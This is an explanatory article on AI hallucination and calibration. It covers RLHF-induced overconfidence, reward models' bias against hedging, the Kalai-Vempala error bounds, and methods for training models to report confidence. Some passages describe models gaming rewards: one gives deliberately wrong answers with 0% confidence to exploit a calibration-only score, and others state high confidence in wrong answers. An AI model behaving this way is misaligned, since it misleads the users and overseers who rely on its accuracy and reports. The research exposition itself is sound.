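Courts have seen many more cases like Mata's. Willison (2025), a software developer, had hoped that publicity about the first widely reported case would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. When he wrote, Charlotin's database listed 116 cases from 12 countries. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October, Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 885 American cases involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People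 without lawyers may be less able to recognize a false citation and less likely to have access to the databases that would expose it.

The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. His total rose by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but going by the quarterly figures, only about 700 of the decisions date from that period. The rest are probably older decisions that took time to reach him, and recent quarters are likely to gain late additions too. The database also leaves out false citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI, so the count can't be used to calculate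 an error rate.

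## GPT-4's calibration before and after training on human preferences

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published measurements of the model's calibration before and after post-training. On a set of exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 after.

### The figure in the technical report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measures GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, grouped these probabilities into bins, and counted how often the options in each bin were right.

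GPT-4 did about equally well on average before and after post-training on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. The post-trained model probably chose much the same answers as before, but with probabilities that no longer matched how often those answers were right.

OpenAI counted all four options, not just the one the model rated most likely, which makes the ECE look smaller. If a model gives 0.97 to its top choice and 0.01 to each of the others, and the top choice is right 80% of the time, the gap for the top choice is 0.17. Each of the other three is right 6.7% of the time on average, a gap of about 0.057. The average gap over the four options is 0.085, half the gap for the top choice. An ECE of 0.074 could therefore mean that GPT-4 was overconfident by about 15 percentage points in the answers it chose, although the exact figure depends on how the errors were distributed. A model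 with no knowledge could also get an ECE of zero by giving 25% to each letter.

The figure shows only the probability GPT-4 assigned to a single letter. It doesn't show how GPT-4 expressed confidence in ordinary replies, where it could hedge and users never saw the probabilities. It also compares only the start and end of post-training, which included training on example answers, safety training and RLHF, so it can't show which step made calibration worse.

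Post-training also improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. GPT-4 also looked better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical exam questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. When GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability, it was right only 55% of the time.

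### Why maximizing a score concentrates probability

In RLHF, a reward model scores each reply, and training shifts probability towards replies with higher scores. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the pretrained model gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and that A is right in 60% of cases. The model is calibrated. Now suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, because A looks more plausible. If the chatbot gives A with probability p, its expected score is

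2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p.

This keeps rising until p = 1, so the best strategy is to answer A every time. The chatbot is still right 60% of the time, but its token probability for A is now 100%.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which stops training short of this extreme. With the standard penalty, the best achievable odds are

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(difference in score ÷ β),

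where β is the strength of the penalty. The old odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If β is 0.5, the new odds are about 11 to 1, or a probability of 92%. The model is now overconfident by 32 points, although it knows exactly as much as before.

This doesn't require any bias in the raters. If the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score would be 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is also highest at p = 1. The expected score rises in a straight line with p, so exaggerating confidence increases it. Pretraining instead uses a proper scoring rule, which is much of why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. Concentration of this kind also explains OpenAI's figure better than a dislike of hedging does, since a model that answers with a single letter can't hedge.

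Outsiders can rarely repeat OpenAI's comparison on a leading commercial model because they would need the pretrained version, but small open models allow a cleaner test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three stages of one model, Mistral 7B: the pretrained version, a version trained on example answers, and that version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices between replies without a separate reward model. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the cause is preference training rather than post-training in general. The test grouped sampled answers by meaning, so the effect isn't limited to multiple-choice letters.

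Some later OpenAI models put nearly all their probability on one option. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. There were no pretrained versions to compare them with, so these figures don't show that post-training was responsible. After a correction fitted to graded answers, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every test. But a correction can't rank answers that all have a probability of 1.0, so GPT-4o mini's token probabilities couldn't help find the errors among nearly half of its MMLU answers.

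### Raters, reward models and hedging

Raters' preferences about wording also matter when a chatbot writes free text. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such preferences in four datasets of paired preferred and rejected texts, used to train an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, although the team had expected raters to favour them. Raters seem to have disliked hedging without liking expressions of certainty. The differences are small, and some of the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

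Plain statements did best, and readers take them as confident, so a chatbot that drops its hedges sounds sure of itself even if it never claims to be certain. In an experiment by the same team, 25 people saw trivia questions with the first words of an AI system's answer, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

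The reward model trained on these datasets had a much clearer preference. For replies to questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Likewise, pretrained versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, and the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine chatbots and similar models from 2023 on MMLU questions, mostly with prompts that asked for a level of certainty. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

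Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model from Zhou's study and four more recent ones, including one that led a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers, when developers should want the opposite. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Removing a single direction from the models' activations significantly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models had mostly learned a simple association between hedging and low quality.

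*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that models may write longer replies when they are uncertain, because they qualify and elaborate more. A developer who penalizes length to stop a reward model from favouring padding could therefore also penalize honest expressions of doubt.

Pretrained models do not necessarily hedge sensibly before RLHF. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Classical Chinese texts, with no post-training. Invented historical events were much less predictable to the model than real ones, so its probabilities carried some information about what was true. But it used expressions of uncertainty more often in replies to familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than to unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Chen and colleagues trace this to the ministers in the source texts, who often say "this foolish minister does not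 know" before giving a detailed answer. They found no useful hedging in seven small English and Japanese models either. Pretraining may produce calibrated probabilities, but a model seems to need further training to express uncertainty usefully in words, and RLHF is a poor way to provide it because the raters dislike hedging.

### Asking for a number

Developers could avoid the problem of wording by asking for confidence as a number, but the number also affects how reward models rate a reply. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a reply and a low score (0 to 3) to another. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the other, whether the reply was good or bad. This fits with Zhou's results, because the high score was compared with an explicit admission of doubt rather than a plain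 statement.

Leng and colleagues compared the confidence scores that chatbots gave before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the scores were fairly spread out before training and bunched near the top afterwards. The effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues say ordinary RLHF makes it worse, but for Llama 3 8B the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions.

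Much of the improvement in Llama's calibration came from more accurate answers rather than better confidence estimates. On school mathematics problems solved step by step, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If it had claimed 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been almost the same, at 0.452 before RLHF and 0.261 after. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 both times, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

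Tian and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They tested chatbots trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the science question set SciQ. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often reducing the ECE by about half.

This is compatible with OpenAI's finding. OpenAI compared token probabilities in two versions of one model, while Tian and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence in models that had already gone through post-training. If RLHF has pushed a model's token probabilities towards 1, its stated confidence can easily be better calibrated than those probabilities but worse calibrated than the pretrained model's. The result from Tian and colleagues is useful to users of commercial chatbots, who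 often can't see token probabilities, but it doesn't show that RLHF preserved calibration.

A lower ECE also doesn't show that the stated percentages help a user identify wrong answers. A chatbot could lower its ECE by giving the same percentage for every answer, if that percentage matched its overall accuracy. In the trivia test by Kang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's percentages distinguished right from wrong answers much better than a constant percentage would.

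The confidence that small models state is often little more informative than a constant percentage. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it give a percentage with each answer. It gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, although only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, so it was a worse guide than the token probabilities, where a measure of how widely the model had spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701. "Just ask" seems to be sound advice only for some models, so a developer has to test it on the model in question.

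### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also learn from problems whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Raters' dislike of hedging no longer affects this reward, but the expected reward still rises linearly with the probability of the favoured answer, so training still pushes the model to concentrate its probability on that answer. Any confidence the model states has no effect on the reward. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 99% or 20% confidence, so this training does not encourage it to report its doubts honestly.

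Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured stated confidence in three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. They sampled ten responses to each problem in a large mathematics set. In every model, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. These models had received several kinds of training, so the correctness reward may be only part of the cause.

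The habit of stating high confidence is hard to undo. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further with a reward that also scored its stated confidence, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces, and this model rarely stated low confidence. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

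According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the training used for reasoning models leads them to produce uncertain phrases, backtrack and explore alternatives, which other models rarely do. A user may therefore see doubt about several steps in a model's reasoning, followed by a reported confidence of 95% in the result.

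## Why models trained on true text still state falsehoods

Preference training can make a chatbot more confident in its errors, but models make errors even before that stage. Some come from false statements in the training text. However, Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. They and two colleagues later extended the proof to cover questions and replies of "I don't know", in work published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

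Kalai and Vempala argue that a model can predict text well and still state falsehoods. Their example is a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to assign them a realistic share of its probability. It therefore generates them about as often as people write them. But the model has no information about most real lunches, so most of the lunches it describes never happened.

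### Using a text generator to sort true from false

The 2026 proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging them. Suppose a tester makes a mixture of statements, half drawn from true text and half drawn at random from plausible false statements. Any language model can sort this mixture. It accepts a statement if its own probability of generating that statement is above a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Theorem 1 then gives a minimum for how often the model generates falsehoods:

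error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V| is the number of plausible true statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ compares the model's output with the true text. It is the difference between the shares of each that consist of statements above the threshold.

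For example, suppose the true text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, and the model has learned 800 of them. It generates each of those 800 statements with probability 1/1,000. It generates statements about the other 200 people just as often, but spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, so each statement has probability 1/365,000. There are 364,000 possible false statements, 364 for each person, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model therefore accepts the 800 birthdays it has learned and rejects every statement about the other 200 people, including the true ones.

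The rejected true statements are 20% of the true half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The ratio |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. The accepted statements make up 80% of both the model's output and the true text, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9% rather than 20% because one guess in 365 is correct by chance.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. The statement's probability in the mixture is 1/(2|E|), because half the mixture is spread evenly over the |E| false statements. Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

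Now suppose the model rejects true statements that make up a share b of the true text, and therefore b/2 of the mixture. By the definition of δ, at least b − δ of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, is false. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

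The proof doesn't depend on the model's design, but the result is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions. Pretraining optimizes for better predictions, so it should already have made this simple correction.

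### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it work out a missing one. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare this to training a program to predict a pet's birthday from its photo, which would fail however good the algorithm was. Predicting the error rate on facts like these requires knowing how many the training text left out.

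Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often further text would state a fact that the existing text lacks, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If any one of the 1,000 mentions had come last, it would have been new information only if it was one of those 200. So about 20% of any further mentions should give birthdays that are not yet in the text. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

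Theorem 3 in the *Nature* paper applies the estimate to facts that follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ once-seen rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday, and N is the number of training examples. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. That minimum is approximate, since with δ at zero the formula gives 18% for 100 million training examples and only 8% for a million.

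The once-seen rate is a share of mentions rather than people. If ten celebrities account for 900 of 1,000 mentions and 100 other people have one mention each, the rate is 10%, although 91% of the people appear only once. The error rate likewise gives more weight to people who come up more often.

Birthdays that appear once in the training text serve as an estimate of how many never appear, and the model can still get the once-seen ones right. Training cannot depend on answers missing from the text, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The model then sorts true and false statements about them no better than a coin toss would. The supplement also describes an algorithm that memorizes every answer in the training text and otherwise guesses as often as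 the text would give an answer. Its error rate is about equal to the once-seen rate, so the minimum error rate cannot be much higher than the theorem states.

### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibrated" has a different meaning in these theorems. So far, it has meant that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same average frequency in the text its training data came from. This definition doesn't involve asking the model how sure it is. The δ in Theorem 1 measures a weak form of this kind of calibration.

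To see that the two can come apart, suppose users now ask for the 1,000 birthdays, and the training text always answers such questions with a date. The model gives the 800 dates it knows with 100% confidence. It could treat the other 200 in three ways:

| Reply when the date is unknown | Wrong replies overall | Matches the training text? | Confidence matches accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, stated with 100% confidence | 19.9% | Yes (δ = 0) | No |
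| A random date, stated with 0.3% confidence | 19.9% | Yes (δ = 0) | Yes |
| "I don't know" | 0% | No (δ = 0.2) | Yes |

The theorem guarantees errors only if the model keeps supplying dates as often as the training text does. Such a model can still accurately report that each guess is almost certainly wrong. A model can avoid the errors by abstaining, which raises δ.

This explains the remark in the *Nature* paper that models "should be poorly calibrated" after post-training, which means that their replies should depart from the frequencies in the training text. In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" in its ordinary sense. They point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can reply that it has none, which takes much less computation than answering correctly. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's calibration, but note that it comes from a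 multiple-choice test and doesn't measure the kind of calibration in their theorem.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent the errors. Suppose writers decline to give a certain person's birthday 10% of the time. A model that matches the text will also decline 10% of the time and give a date the other 90%, even if it has never seen the date. It has learned how often people abstain on that question, which is different from learning to abstain when it lacks the answer.

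### Capitals, letter counts and article references

Capital cities appear many times in any large body of text, so their once-seen rate is about zero and Theorem 3 does not imply that models must make errors about them. In practice, models rarely get them wrong. Some birthdays, such as those of celebrities, also appear in many places, but others may appear only in an obituary.

Models sometimes give wrong answers even when the question contains all the information they need. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model received the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

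Theorem 1 covers these errors too, because a model that represents something poorly will also classify statements about it poorly. For example, an older type of language model predicted each word from only the previous two. It could not tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that determines the answer appeared before those two words. If both versions are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

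The once-seen account explains invented article references less well. Scholars publicize their work, so a paper's details usually appear in several places, such as the author's web page, a CV and indexes. The once-seen rate should therefore be low, but invented references were among the most notorious early errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but something else caused many of these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model must store a great deal besides titles. A database built from the same training text would list the references correctly.

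*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a study of GPT-4.1, suggests how often a reference may need to appear in the training text before a model can reproduce it accurately. In computer science, the model's references were more accurate for papers with more citations, and almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000. Citations are only a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training text, and the instructions effectively ruled out "I don't know", which probably led the model to invent more references. Even so, two or three appearances in the training text were evidently not enough.

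The 2025 preprint lists several other causes, including errors in the training text, questions that no computer could answer in a reasonable time, and questions unlike anything in the training text. Its example of the last is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which is close to the question BlenderBot got wrong.

### Experiments on the once-seen rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, and trained them on lists giving a film's actors, director, genre and year. As the once-seen rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lists rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory allows the share of false lists to rise less than the once-seen rate because its formula subtracts δ-like mismatches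 with the training text, which also grew.

They then trained four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again made fewer false statements when a smaller share of the facts appeared only once in training. Next they made the models match the training text less closely, which according to the theory should permit fewer errors. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut the smallest T5 model's rate of false statements by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, though ordinary training would have improved it slightly. GPT-2 made more false statements when the repetition came late in training, and 8–10% fewer when it came first.

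These results support the direction of the theory's predictions better than their numerical values. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effects varied considerably with the model and data, and they tested only small, old models on two narrow kinds of text, film listings and invented biographies. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently the two researchers who proved the original theorem.

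*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models trained on invented biographies were overconfident about people missing from the training text, but still less confident than about people who appeared in it. So although pretraining on arbitrary facts produces errors, the model's token probabilities can help identify them.

Missing facts may explain only a modest part of current models' errors on well-documented subjects. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to reliably recall 25–33% of them when asked without the article. Letting models reason recovered 40–65% of the facts that they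 had stored but could not recall directly.

The strongest models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. This suggests that such failures often come from poor recall rather than gaps in the training text. However, the study tested facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in training. Its results are weak evidence about obituaries or minutes of town meetings, where facts seen only once should be much more common.

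### Objections to the assumptions

The original proof assumes that, given the training text, every statement outside it is equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that this would make discovery impossible. For example, a model could do no better than chance at proposing a new material, even though chemistry makes some candidates far more plausible than others.

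Their revised theory adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that each have a reasonable chance of being true. If the chance is 50%, a model should produce one discovery for every false statement it makes from the frontier. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. If this holds more widely, the repetition that Miao and Kearns recommend could also make a model less inventive.

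Kalai and Vempala partly anticipated the objection. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, and they say there is no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. They also prove a weaker version in which some unseen facts can be more likely than others. For instance, if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and guess correctly more often. Uzunoglu and colleagues reply that discoveries fall between arbitrary facts and facts that follow from rules, since scientists often reach them by making plausible guesses.

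Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework counts a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training text, and counts everything else as a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia would count as false. This matters little for birthdays if we assume the source contains them all, but it makes the theory a poor guide to statements a model could work out for itself.

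Das and Srivastava keep this definition and ask whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense. They prove that this isn't enough, because errors depend on "innovation", the probability that the model produces a statement that was not in its training text. In this framework, a model with zero innovation makes no errors, and any other model almost certainly makes some.

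Under its weaker assumptions, one of Kalai and Vempala's original formulas gives no useful minimum error rate once the training text is large enough, which left open the possibility that more text would eliminate the errors. Das and Srivastava also show that more text would not do so if the model still makes statements it has never seen, because the minimum then depends on how often it makes such statements. They assume that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, so the objection from scientific discovery applies to their proof as well.

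### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala wrote in their introduction that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's announcement rejects that claim outright because models can abstain. Many readers have still taken this work as proof that chatbots will always hallucinate. The Decoder reported it that way in *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, and Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* tells students that hallucinations are inevitable and lists the 2025 preprint as a source. The "must" in the original title probably encouraged this reading.

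The preprint describes a simple counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The program would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly, so δ would be large. It would also decline to answer most of what people ask a chatbot.

A separate argument that errors are inevitable comes from the theory of computation. For any list of computer programs, one can construct a set of questions and right answers on which every program fails at least once. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but points out that it doesn't determine how often a program fails on the questions people actually ask. The paper also proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability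 of an error as small as one likes. This proof shows only that such a combination exists, not that anyone could assemble it in practice.

The evidence therefore shows at most that a model will state some falsehoods if it closely imitates its training text and answers questions about arbitrary facts that the text left out. Post-training can teach the model to abstain instead of closely imitating its training text, though Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which give no credit for abstaining work against this. Abstaining is useful only if the model can identify which answers it lacks. Otherwise it will also withhold answers it would have got right, as Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have done with biomedical references.

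## Teaching GPT-3 and later models to state their confidence

In May 2022 Lin and colleagues reported training GPT-3 to write after each answer how likely that answer was to be right, for example "Confidence: 61%". As far as they knew, nobody had previously shown a language model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. GPT-3 produced both the answer and the number, whereas BlenderBot had needed a separate calibrator to decide when to hedge.

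### Training GPT-3 on its own accuracy

The team, from Oxford and OpenAI, chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's abilities in it differed so much from a person's. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on calculations like 2 × 3 × 7, so it couldn't become calibrated by imitating human doubts. The team divided the 21 types of test question into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format.

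For training, the researchers used addition, subtraction and a few related tasks such as rounding. In each sub-task, they generated 100 questions, collected GPT-3's answers and labelled every answer with the percentage that were right. If GPT-3 got 19 right, all 100 training examples, including the 19 with right answers, contained the question, GPT-3's answer and "Confidence: 19%".

This gave about 10,000 examples with rather crude labels. As the paper notes, this labeling rule could attach low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. With long training on these labels, GPT-3 learned the average accuracy for each sub-task at the expense of differences between individual answers, so the team stopped after about 2,700 examples. They tested only the confidence, using the answers GPT-3 had given before this training.

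One test set contained multiplication, division and related tasks, and the other contained questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 100. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training sub-tasks and 65% on the questions with several right answers, so to be calibrated on those questions it had to state much higher confidence than was usual in its training data. The table gives the mean squared error in percent (the Brier score times 100), where lower is better.

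| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| P(True), after similar training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Constant chosen on the training questions | 34.1 | 15.3 |

On questions with several right answers, the stated numbers did much better than anything else. Token probability was at a disadvantage because GPT-3 had to divide its probability among the right answers. The constant was about 31 points too low. If someone had known the right level in advance, a constant would have scored about 24.4, so the stated numbers must have contained some information about individual questions.

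On multiplication and division, the stated numbers did clearly worse than token probability and no better than the constant. They differed from actual accuracy by 19 points on average, compared with 8.5 for the constant. Poor calibration probably cancelled out any gain from the model's ability to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

The results also depended on the training set. When the team trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead, its stated confidence scored 36.3 on questions with several right answers, barely better than the 37.4 for token probability (lower is better). GPT-3 gets most of these arithmetic problems wrong, so the training set had hardly any confidence labels above 50%, and GPT-3 seems to have stated only percentages it had seen in training.

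A second version used five labels in place of numbers. It scored 29.0 on questions with several right answers, which was worse than the numbers, and 12.7 on multiplication and division, which was better. The labels "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better than words running from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3 evidently learned the scale from the examples rather than from the meanings of the words.

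### Whether GPT-3 was copying its token probabilities

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 didn't simply learn to write out the probability it had given to the tokens of its answer, because its stated numbers did far better than those probabilities (22.0 against 37.4 in the table). This argument isn't conclusive, because GPT-3 could also have scored better by learning to adjust all the probabilities upwards before writing them out.

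Their other evidence avoids this problem. They compared the methods' errors on each sub-task in multiplication and division. The errors of stated numbers and of the five labels rose and fell together, but correlated only moderately with the errors of token probability. If GPT-3 had been copying token probabilities, its stated confidence should have had high errors on much the same sub-tasks as they did.

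GPT-3 might instead have learned a simple rule, such as stating low confidence when the numbers are long. To test this, the team built a small statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It scored 17.7 on multiplication and division, much worse than the five-label version's 12.7. But on questions with several right answers, it scored 29.7 against 29.0, so simple cues could explain nearly all of the five-label version's performance there.

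Lin and colleagues think that GPT-3 was drawing on information it already had about whether its answers were right. They found that 50 examples in the prompt, without any training, calibrated it nearly as well as fine-tuning did. Fifty examples cover so few of the possible questions that GPT-3 could hardly have learned from them what makes arithmetic difficult. Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and Anthropic soon tested the idea more directly.

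### A reward for honest probabilities

Lin and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled than their labels, but supervised training was easier to run through OpenAI's interface. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, carried out a version of the idea at MIT. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

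reward = correctness − (c − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c².

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. On average the first term is worth p, and the second is the expected Brier score:

expected reward = p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)².

A model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence c equal to p, its probability of being correct. Claiming certainty gives an average of 2p − 1, which is lower by (1 − p)². When p is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6 and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Under the usual reward for correctness alone, the average would be 0.6 whatever confidence the model stated.

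Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone wouldn't create this incentive. At p = 0.6, an honest report has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, but a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier training methods, which scored only the confidence, could teach models to give such answers.

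Other proper scoring rules can't always replace the squared error. Under the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no upper limit, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence would score about −0.07 on average. An absurd answer with 0% confidence would score zero, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

The model still gets more reward for guessing than for abstaining. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and can earn at most zero, but a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10%. A model trained this way should learn to give its best guess and state its confidence accurately, leaving the user to decide whether to rely on the answer.

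### Results within and outside the training tasks

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and in two-thirds of cases the team had removed one or both of the two needed paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. The team then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

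| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other tests | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
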